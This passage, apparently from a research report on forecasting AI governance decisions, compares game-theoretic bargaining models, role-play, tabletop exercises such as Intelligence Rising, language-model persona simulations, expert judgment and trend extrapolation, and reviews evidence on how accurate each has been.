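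A forecaster can count the leading developers but cannot measure μ or e. With two teams that know nothing about each other, the risk is zero at e = 0.5 and 50% at e = 1, so the percentages depend almost entirely on a guess about how much the companies dislike each other. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. It suggests that developers will take more risks when a new competitor arrives or when one of them learns that a rival has nearly caught up.

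Green quotes the game theorist Martin Shubik's list of what formal game theory usually assumes: players calculate accurately with almost no effort, know everything about their environment and have clear goals that never change. The race model relaxes only the assumption of complete knowledge. It also leaves out most of what the researcher Peter Bennett found missing from classic models, such as links between issues. For example, a government may care about chip exports, Taiwan and AI safety at once, and concede on one to gain on another.

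Frontier AI is nonetheless one of the better subjects for game theory. Green reviews a study of competing electricity companies, which suggested that the method works best when there are a few players who know each other well and meet repeatedly. That description fits the companies training the largest models, but it poorly fits a legislature writing its first licensing law.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

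In the race model, every team has the same aims. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita began publishing forecasts in the 1980s from his own model, in which named parties want different things. Experts on the dispute supply three numbers for each party: its position on a scale from 0 to 100, its capability to influence the result, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others. A powerful party that is busy with something else can therefore count for less than a weaker one that cares a great deal.

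On the licensing question, 0 means no rules and 100 means a strict licence for every training run above a low threshold. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Party | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight (capability × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 800 |
| Legislature | 60 | 80 | 0.3 | 24 | 1,440 |
| Campaign group | 90 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 1,620 |
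| Total | | | | 82 | 3,860 |

The simplest bargaining forecast is the mean position weighted by capability times salience. Here it is 3,860/82, or about 47. A position of 47 might mean a licence for only the very largest runs. The legislature has the most capability, but the company has the most weight because it cares much more about the outcome.

The mean assumes that the parties compromise. If they vote instead, with their weights as votes, the forecast is the position that beats every other in a direct contest. The legislature's 60 beats the company's 20 by 42 to 40, because the campaign group prefers 60 over 20. But if the company's salience is 0.85 instead of 0.80, a difference no expert can detect, its weight becomes 42.5 and its position wins. The voting forecast then drops from 60 to 20, while the mean falls only from 47 to 46.

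Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds rounds of bargaining. Each party estimates whether it would gain by pressing another to move, which depends on its chance of winning that contest. A third party supports whichever side is closer to its own position, and its support counts for more the bigger the difference in distance. If the company challenges the campaign group, the company's support is its weight times the distance between the two positions, or 40 × 70 = 2,800. The campaign group's own support is 18 × 70 = 1,260, and the legislature, which is 10 points closer to the group than to the company, adds 24 × 10 = 240. The company's chance of winning is 2,800/4,300, or 65%.

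Parties that expect to lose make concessions, and a party with low salience may give in without resisting. The program updates all the positions and repeats the process until they settle. The forecast is the position with the most support at the end, and the program also lists which parties moved. A forecaster can use that list to look for deals, or to see which party would have to change its mind for the result to change. The forecast still depends on the opinions of experts, who estimate the input numbers, choose the parties, and define each point on the scale. They have to decide, for example, whether "the legislature" is one party or several factions that disagree.

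### Simulated interaction

In a simulated interaction, people play the parties and negotiate, and the outcome is the forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent and matching the simulation to the real situation in its key respects. In his account in Knowledge at Wharton, participants first receive a brief description of their role and then read about the situation. They meet and argue, and may or may not reach a decision. The administrator repeats the session with new groups and uses the share of groups that reach each decision as its probability.

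The written description matters most. For his tests, Green used accounts by neutral but informed observers and chose real conflicts that players were unlikely to recognise. He based one description on a television documentary about an investment decision at British Steel, disguised the company, and had the description checked by a professor who had worked for one of the managers involved.

If seven out of ten groups agree on a licence, the forecast is 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. More groups would reduce that error, but they would not correct for a description that left out an important party or exaggerated a deadline, because every group would work from the same mistake.

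The advantage of role-playing over role thinking is that nobody has to work out in advance how each party will respond to the others' responses, because the players find out by interacting. Green reports that Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of competing generators before the government split up a state-owned rival. The executives ignored the result because the players' behaviour was so different from what they thought competitors would and should do. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is a single anecdote, and companies rarely report simulations that misled them.

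Armstrong thought role-playing was especially useful for conflicts between two parties. A pay dispute fits that description, but a licensing bill is harder to simulate because it involves hundreds of people and passes through committees, both chambers and the White House over many months. An afternoon's simulation could probably cover one step, such as two company heads and a committee chair trying to agree on a licensing threshold.

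### Intelligence Rising

A tabletop exercise is a longer, more structured game in which players take the roles of companies and governments in a scenario. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from April 2025, drew on such exercises. The best-documented one on AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

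Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each one commits to its moves without seeing the others'. A team may take two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and it divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its policy actions, its research, or both secret.

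The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power. Through research, a team advances through a series of technologies to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

The facilitators describe several patterns:

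- Companies race each other almost every time research is public.
- The Chinese government and its company usually act as one team, while the American companies cooperate with their government but often deceive it.
- Governments react to problems late. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- In quite a few games, the team in second place attacks the leader to stop it from finishing first.
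- Agreements to slow down are rare. When there is one, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats.
- No team has ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice explicitly in almost every game.

The last pattern is striking because many of the players worked on AI safety or were training to. It also matches the race model, in which rivals trade safety for speed. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the game's designers built its first full version at the institute that had published the race model. The players also knew that the game was about to end, so a team that delayed on the last turn would lose, while a real company can survive delaying a launch by six months.

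Some patterns come partly from the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, and facilitators then observed governments falling behind. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra dice checks representing Congress or the courts, so it is unsurprising that nationalisation was more common in China. The rules may well be realistic, but to the extent that they produced these patterns, the games are not evidence for them.

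Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, judged the moves and wrote the paper. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory, and the paper mostly describes patterns as happening "often" or "usually" instead of counting them. The players came through word of mouth, mainly from the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Even American players were bad at switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one, and nobody checked whether players portrayed Chinese leaders accurately.

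The part of the game that turned out to be accurate was the pace of AI progress. The designers had made it faster than they expected so that players would consider the possibility, and were chagrined when it proved surprisingly close to reality.

Nobody can yet check whether the patterns in players' decisions match what real decision-makers will do, because the situations in the games haven't occurred. Facilitators could make the patterns testable by recording every game, counting how often each pattern appears, and restating each one as a conditional forecast with a date. For example, they might forecast that if the United States and China agree to slow AI development, one of them will publicly accuse the other of cheating within two years.

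### Language models as the players

Recruiting 43 groups took four years, but a language model can play the same scene thousands of times in an afternoon. Researchers have therefore begun to give models the roles of real people and compare the models' choices with what those people did.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to simulate how 710 members of the parliament voted on 47 important votes from 2024. The researchers gave each model a member's name, age, country, party and political group, along with speeches from the debate with the names removed, and asked it to vote. The best model, the open-weight Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed and false predictions of each kind of vote. Always guessing "for" scored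 0.666. The model predicted a political group's majority position correctly 86% of the time, but it almost never predicted an abstention.

National party was the most useful input, so much of the model's accuracy came from party alignments. The speeches also came from the debate on the proposal itself, when most groups had already decided. A forecaster predicting a vote a year away would have no such speeches.

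The same caution applies to *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the past tweets of members of Congress, had them write new tweets about a bill, and predicted votes from the similarity between members' tweets. The median accuracy over 13 bills was 0.87, but the method sometimes did worse than assuming that everyone would follow their party. To predict the votes of one tenth of the members, it also needed to know how the other nine tenths had voted on the same bill. It can therefore fill in missing votes, but in this form it can't forecast a vote that hasn't happened.

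The US Federal Reserve is a better test, because its committee sets interest rates eight times a year and its members often speak in public. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) simulated 17 of the committee's 19 members, each with a language model given that person's past statements. Before each meeting, the simulated members received the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates and answered 30 policy questions. The paper scored the answers by how strongly they favoured higher rates and averaged the scores.

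Over 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, this index predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates with an accuracy of 0.69. Always predicting "hold" scored 0.47, and repeating the committee's previous decision scored 0.78. Repeating the previous decision is wrong whenever the committee changes course, which happened seven times. The index correctly predicted two of those changes, but it missed all six cuts. On the meetings after the model's training data ended, the index did no better than always predicting "hold".

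*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result, with correct forecasts for 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. Its simulated committee had three members, each representing a type of policymaker, who debated options and then voted. But the inputs included the financial markets' odds for each outcome two days before the meeting, when there is often little doubt left. A forecaster using only those odds might have done as well.

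Company executives are closer to the people who decide on AI. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared 6,075 answers with the real finance chiefs' survey responses. The averages were close (56.6 for the model, 60.1 for the executives), but the model's answers varied too little. For executives answering the survey for the first time, the spread of its answers was about a quarter of the real spread. When the model was given an executive's earlier answers, the spread rose to 90% of the real one.

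A model that knows only the public facts about an AI company's leader will therefore probably respond as a typical executive would, which is a problem if the leader is unusual. The finance chiefs were also only stating expectations, which is different from deciding whether to approve a $10 billion data centre.

Models agree less with people in scenarios than in routine votes. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students who had played four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models were given the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. They chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match 17% to 33% of the time. The students were not real decision-makers, and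 a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

Language models seem better at predicting the direction in which a change in circumstances shifts people's choices. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2026) simulated experiments in which groups made foreign-policy choices, some as equals and some with a leader who heard advice. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

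Another problem with tests on past events is that the model may have memorized how they ended. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played both sides of the Cuban Missile Crisis 60 times, and 93% of the games ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. But in the games that lasted four moves, the first, second and third moves matched the historical account only 54%, 44% and 35% of the time. The model usually reached the real outcome by a different route, as one would expect if it had memorized the outcome without the reasons for it.

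Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work, according to research that *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews. That paper instead tested models on a conflict that began after their training ended. Graham and colleagues avoided the problem because the individual survey answers had never been published. Several of these studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may predict people better. But newer models' training data also covers more of the past, which leaves fewer decisions to test them on.

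It is also unclear whether a simulation shows how the decision-makers would behave or only how the model playing them behaves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had different models lead rival nuclear powers in the same fictional crisis. The models behaved very differently, and their behaviour depended far more on which model was playing than on which country it led. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), which simulates firms through fifty years of technological change, treats its results as facts about the models, not about real companies. Anyone who simulates OpenAI's board should at least use several models, because if their results differ, the forecast mostly reflects the models rather than the board.

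### What all six methods share

All of these methods require knowing what the parties want, which the parties often hide. An outsider simulating OpenAI's negotiations with Congress in the spring of 2026 would not have known about the break in its pretraining loss, and so would have misjudged what the company believed about its own technology.

Parties also bluff, which can distort the bargaining model's result. If the company at 20 persuades the experts that its real position is 0, the weighted mean falls from 47 to 37. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. A forecaster who had entered the threat as OpenAI's position would have been wrong within the week. In *Intelligence Rising*, players deceive each other in most games, but nobody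 knows whether real companies and governments do so as often.

A model of a decision-maker can also fail because that person leaves. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days with a largely new board, so a model of the old board would have been out of date within a week. Helm and Dassori's test took place under a single Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, whose term as chair ended in May 2026, so it offers no evidence that the method works after a change of leader. This problem is worse for longer forecasts, since an AI timeline that runs to 2035 covers at least two US presidential elections.

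Finally, these methods have many inputs and little data to estimate them from. Farmer and Lafond's trend method needs only two inputs and estimates both from the record, while the bargaining example needs nine, all of them opinions. If the experts could be wrong by 0.2 about each party's salience, the weighted mean could be anywhere from 38 to 53, even if the positions and capabilities are right. A forecaster who already expects a weak law can find reasonable inputs that predict one. She can guard against this by writing the inputs down before she sees the result and publishing the whole range. The same precautions apply to role-plays and language models, where the inputs are paragraphs of description and small changes are much harder to notice.

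## How accurate are forecasts of political and strategic decisions?

The inputs to these methods are mostly opinions, so the best reason to trust a method is that it has predicted real decisions. In the most direct comparison, Kesten Green gave different kinds of forecasters the same disputes and lists of possible outcomes, then counted which forecasts were right.

### Eight disguised conflicts

For each disguised dispute, Green asked participants to pick the most likely decision from a list, and discarded answers from anyone who recognised the case. One dispute was a 1975 crisis in which Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates. Iraq had threatened to bomb the dam, and both armies were gathering at the border. Participants chose between Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam, and Syria releasing more water, which is what Syria did.

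*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared forecasts of eight conflicts, five from Green's earlier work and three new ones. Game theorists read about the conflicts and forecast the decisions. Some students did so using only their own judgement, while others role-played the parties in groups. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, and "chance" is the score from picking an outcome at random.

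| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
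| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

In a comparison of methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts, 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts and did no better than students, who made 354 forecasts with no training or method. Neither group was much better than chance. The 105 simulated interactions, which used role-playing, were right twice as often as the game theorists and beat them in every conflict. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had typically expected 50% accuracy from game theorists and 40% from role-playing. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more experience.

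Repeating the role-play with different groups made the forecasts much more accurate. The groups' most common outcome matched the real decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer matched it in three. If each group is more likely to reach the true outcome than any other outcome, wrong answers tend to be split among the alternatives and the right one becomes the most common.

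Eight conflicts is still a small sample. The simulations' accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% across conflicts, so running more groups on the same eight would add little evidence about the method's accuracy on other conflicts. If the eight were a random sample of all such disputes, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy would be about 45% to 79%. But Green chose conflicts with enough information available to write up, so the sample was not random.

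### Experts, analogies and role thinking

Knowing about conflicts doesn't seem to help by itself. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, Green and Armstrong found that experts using unaided judgement were right in 32% of cases and undergraduates in 29%. Role thinking did no better. When 27 postgraduates at a naval college and 103 organisational behaviour students tried it on nine conflicts, the postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, against 28% for chance. Forecasts from simulated interaction were right 60% of the time.

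Experts forecast more accurately when a procedure made them use what they knew. In Green's doctoral thesis, experts who used structured analogies were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used their own judgement.

Role-playing requires little more effort than the alternatives. Green estimated that ten simulations of one conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description, which the other methods also need.

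### Objections to the experiments

The forecasts from game theorists may not be a test of game theory. Green emailed 558 addresses for his first study and got usable forecasts from 21 people, who spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations and rated how far each had applied game theory, with an average rating of 2.2 on a scale from zero to ten. A game theorist who spent a week building a model and collecting data on the parties might do better, though Green searched for published evidence of this and found very little. His results do suggest that paying a game theorist for a quick opinion is a waste of money.

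Game theorists forecast better than role-players in one conflict, which Green later removed. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug, and game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts, role-players in 76%, and people using their own judgement in 34%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for leaving the case out because the drug's consumers took no part in the decision, so there was no interaction to simulate. Removing it lowered the game theorists' average in the first study from 37% to 28%, the same as chance. Armstrong had recommended role-playing for interactions before Green ran the study, so he did not invent the rule to suit the result. Still, the drug case suggests that game theorists may be useful for predicting a self-interested party that does not have to bargain with anyone.

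Green also supplied the possible outcomes in advance, whereas a real forecaster has to think of them herself and may miss the one that happens. Six of the eight lists of outcomes were compiled after the dispute had ended. The writer of the material may also have unintentionally emphasised the facts that turned out to matter. Every group of forecasters read the same material, so this doesn't obviously favour role-playing over the other methods, but 62% may overestimate role-playing's accuracy for a dispute that is still going on.

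Critics also worried about using students as players. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of professional negotiators, managers and mediators. Both groups talked for an hour and a half without reaching agreement, but when Green asked what would have happened, both chose the real outcome. So did 16 of the 20 student groups. Two professional groups are too few to show whether experience helps.

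Armstrong replied to the reviewers' other objections. He dropped each conflict in turn to test whether a single one drove the result, and role-playing still made 42% to 54% fewer errors than the game theorists. He also compared the three easiest conflicts with the three hardest, to test whether Green had chosen unusually hard ones, and the advantage of role-playing over unaided judgement was about the same in both groups. He argued that the design favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many role-players were students in a class.

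These are good answers, but Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had pioneered role-playing as a forecasting method, collected much of the data in Green's first study, and told Green that the journal would accept the paper if he dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. By 2005 Green could find no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's. A replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be more useful than further checks on the same eight conflicts.

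Counting only exact matches can also understate the value of role-playing. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement gave a 12% chance that the two sides would cancel their contract, while role-playing gave 42%, and the sides did cancel. Role-playing still gave an agreement as the most likely outcome, so its forecast would count as wrong, but the 42% would have been a useful warning.

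### The 90% record of the bargaining model

Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model has a more famous record of about 90% accuracy at the CIA. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used the model under the name Policon. A Hoover Institution article quotes Feder as saying that the agency tested it on "scores of issues" before the outcomes were known. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, reports more than 1,700 cases, and *The New Nostradamus*, a forum post quoting a magazine profile, credits him with over 2,000 predictions. It is therefore unclear how many forecasts the 90% figure covers. Bueno de Mesquita says that most of these assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

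Green pointed out in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita answered that Feder had scored forecasts in two ways, as "on target" if they came close to the real outcome and as a "bull's eye" if they were exactly right. The model and the analysts were both on target about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's eye in about 60% of cases and the analysts in about 30%. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the model was right. The bull's-eye rates are the more informative comparison, and the difference is large, but outsiders can't check it without the questions and answers.

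In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) addresses two objections from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The first is that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replies by listing questions he had forecast, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were plainly important, but the list does not show how often a no-change forecast would have been right. The second objection is that beating individual experts is easy, because the average of several experts routinely does it.

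European Union decisions provided an open test of that objection. Robert Thomson and colleagues collected each party's position, influence and salience on 162 contested issues, together with the outcomes, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Another member of the project, Christopher Achen, found that the weighted mean of the starting positions did at least as well as any of the complex models. Bueno de Mesquita then ran the same data through his original model and a newer one, which adds a fourth input for how determined each party is to stick to its position. The table shows the size of the errors when all parties have equal influence.

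| Forecast | Median error, 162 issues | Mean error, 162 issues | Median error, 9 issues | Mean error, 9 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.5 | 30.2 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| New model | 12.7 | 22.8 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Weighted mean of starting positions | 14.4 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

The original model, the source of the 90% figure, did clearly worse than averaging its own inputs. Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to European governments negotiating with each other constantly, trading favours across issues and seldom threatening anyone, whereas his models assume that parties may coerce each other. The new model did much better on the nine issues for which he had data on determination. For the 162 issues he had no such data, so he gave every party the same middling value, and the model roughly tied with the weighted mean. He reports that a bargaining model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues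 had a mean error of 19.5, lower than either.

The test covered only nine issues, and the new model's inventor ran it on outcomes that were already public. The most reliable lesson is Achen's finding that most of the predictive information lies in what each party wants and how much it cares, and that one line of arithmetic captures nearly all of it, at least where the parties usually compromise.

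Bueno de Mesquita also compared the new model with a no-change forecast over a much longer period. He gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries and used it to forecast how democratic each would be in every year until 2008. The no-change forecast was more accurate until about 1990, and the model was more accurate afterwards. He ran this test around 2010, when he already knew that democracy had spread after the Cold War. Extrapolating the trend would also have been harder to beat than assuming no change, because democracy had been spreading since the mid-1970s.

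### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

Tetlock's study, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, is the largest test of what political experts can predict. According to The Washington Times (2012), it lasted 20 years and collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock usually asked experts to assign probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. He compared their forecasts with those of mechanical rules that gave all three outcomes equal probability, used base rates, or extended the country's recent trend.

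The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat a rule that gave every outcome equal probability, and they did worse than extrapolation. The best groups of people predicted no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for crude extrapolation and 47% for formal statistical models of each series. Specialists did little better than educated outsiders. According to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters*, regional experts were not much better than random guessing about their own region. Experts also tended to give too much probability to change. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory, but they did not beat the statistical models.

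Many of Tetlock's questions were about quantities, such as economic growth, government debt and military budgets, where extrapolation is a natural choice, so his result applies less to forecasting whether two governments in a standoff will go to war. His forecasters also worked alone, without training or feedback on their accuracy.

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of questions, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone that year. Most questions resolved within a year. The organisers chose questions for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded those that the base rate alone could nearly settle.

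The project's combined forecasts had Brier scores 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. The tournament used the original version of the score, under which random guessing would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions and the best individual scored 0.14. A perfectly calibrated person who was always 93% sure would score 0.13.

The Good Judgment Project identified the top 2% of its volunteers each year as superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, so luck explains only part of their success. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. An hour of training in base rates and probability also improved accuracy, and the effect lasted through all four years. The project advised forecasters to start from the outside view, meaning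 the base rate for similar cases, and then adjust for the details of the case. Under this approach, forecasters would use their model of a decision-maker to adjust the base rate rather than replace it.

Part of the gain came from following the news. The tournament averaged each person's score over every day a question was open, so people who frequently updated their forecasts did better. In the third year, trained volunteers made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9. Frequent updating is less useful to somebody who must decide today about a law that may pass in a year.

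Tetlock has said that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%, but this is the worst-documented claim about the project. IFP traces the similar claim that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30% to an unsourced leak to *The Washington Post*. The tournament's other results do not depend on this comparison with analysts.

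### Nine judges with a long record

When the same people make decisions repeatedly, a statistical model can learn each person's habits. In 2002 the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and the law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set out to forecast how the US Supreme Court would decide every case in its coming term. Their model used six facts about each case, including which lower court had decided it, its area of law, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The model consisted of a simple decision tree for each justice, built from 628 earlier cases that the same nine justices had decided. The researchers also asked legal scholars and lawyers to forecast cases in their own fields.

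The model correctly predicted whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court in 75% of cases, and the experts in 59%. On the votes of individual justices, accuracy was nearly equal, at about 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The model's advantage came from better predictions for justices near the ideological centre, whose votes decide close cases. It did not use the legal arguments.

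The Court overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review, often around 70% of them, so always predicting "overturn" would probably have beaten the experts and come close to the model. A later model by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) covered nearly two centuries of decisions and predicted 70% of outcomes correctly. Over the most recent hundred years, it beat a well-chosen simple rule by almost five percentage points, a modest improvement given how much data the Court provides.

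The 2002 model also had unusually good conditions because the same nine justices had sat together since 1994, longer than any other group of nine in modern times. A forecaster predicting a newly appointed justice's votes would have no such record and would have to rely on the records of judges who seemed similar.

### Forecasting wars

Wars result from decisions, but forecasters usually treat them as a time series, because most countries are at peace in most months and wars that have started tend to continue. In *The Next Generation of Crisis Prediction*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) built statistical models that forecast conflict month by month, up to six months ahead, using conditions in each country and in the countries linked to it. They report few false alarms or missed conflicts, and about the same accuracy on new months as on the ten years of data used to build the models.

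A highly accurate model can still produce many false alarms. Models that forecast the outbreak of instability six to 24 months ahead typically have an AUC of about 0.8, where AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that later has a crisis than to one that doesn't. If 4 of 200 countries will have a crisis, a typical model with an AUC of 0.8 could flag 57 countries and catch 3 of the 4, with 54 false alarms. Accuracy falls only slowly as the forecast reaches further ahead, which suggests that the models mostly detect lasting conditions such as poverty or a history of conflict, and provide little information about what will start a particular war.

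In 2020 the Violence Early-Warning System, a project led from Uppsala University, ran a competition to forecast how much the number of battle deaths would change in each African country between October 2020 and March 2021. One benchmark was a forecast of no change, which proved hard to beat, especially on a score based on absolute error. This was partly because the median forecast minimises absolute error, and for most countries the median change is zero. Squared error penalises big misses more heavily and gives models more credit for forecasting that a conflict might escalate.

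In November 2020, during the period the competition covered, war broke out in the Ethiopian region of Tigray and became one of the deadliest of the century. A forecast of no change made that September would have been almost exactly right for most of Africa but far too low for Ethiopia. The organisers' next competition asked teams to give probabilities for the full range of possible death tolls, so a forecaster could rate peace as likely and still give some probability to a catastrophe.

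### Which method for which question

Whether extrapolating trends or modeling the decision-makers works better depends mainly on how much relevant history a question has. Budgets and monthly conflict deaths have past values to extrapolate, and people who reason about the actors tend to predict more change than occurs. When the same people decide similar cases repeatedly, the useful history is their past decisions, and an actor-centred forecast can beat the base rate, though usually by a little. In one-off confrontations, which have no such record, acting out the dispute has produced far more accurate forecasts than expert opinion.

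These results measure different things, so comparing 62% with 75% doesn't show which method is better. Green compared his forecasters with chance, not with a no-change forecast or a base rate, which would be a harder test. He also studied only disputes that had already reached a critical point, whereas the war forecasters had to predict whether a crisis would occur at all. Someone who role-played every possible dispute would therefore predict far too many dramatic decisions.

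A forecaster can combine base rates with role-play by estimating separately whether a negotiation will happen and how it would end. Take the bill that would require a licence for large AI training runs. Suppose base rates for similar bills give a 20% chance that Congress brings it to a final negotiation this year, and seven of ten simulated negotiations end in a licence. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. If no law passes, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02, while the role-play's 70% would get 0.49. If the negotiation does begin, the forecaster should move quickly to 70%, because the 20% no longer applies.

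Predicting whether a company that has always kept its models private will publish the next one is similar to predicting a Supreme Court decision, because the same few people have faced the question several times. Whether a government would seize a company's models during a crisis has no close precedent, so simulation is the better choice. However, the evidence for simulation comes from disputes in which the parties were already known and a decision was near. Nobody has shown that it works for a confrontation five years away, when the forecaster would first have to guess who will be involved.

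## How accurate is trend extrapolation for technology, and when do decisions break a trend?

Forecasters know far more about how well extrapolation works for technology than about how well role-play works for crises, because companies and statistical agencies have recorded the costs of ordinary products for decades. Researchers can fit a trend to the data up to 1980, for example, and compare its forecast for 1990 with what the product cost that year. They can run thousands of these tests, called backtests.

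### Backtests on cost curves

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. One was a general form of Moore's law, under which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936 and under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For every technology and starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and used it to forecast later costs.

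Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Choosing one of the other formulas over another made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year and its cumulative production doubles every three years, it becomes 27% cheaper with each doubling (0.9³ is 0.73). Both laws then fit the same history, and their forecasts differ only if production starts growing faster or slower.

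Farmer and Lafond used similar data to test their error range. They fitted each trend to only five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as their formula predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Fitting the trend to 16 yearly changes made the errors smaller, which suggests that most of these technologies improved at a fairly steady rate. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

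Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year. That implies roughly $0.34 for 2023, in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical 2023 cost of $0.26. The forecast was about 30% too high after ten years, well within the one-standard-deviation range from Farmer and Lafond's formula, which is a factor of two either way.

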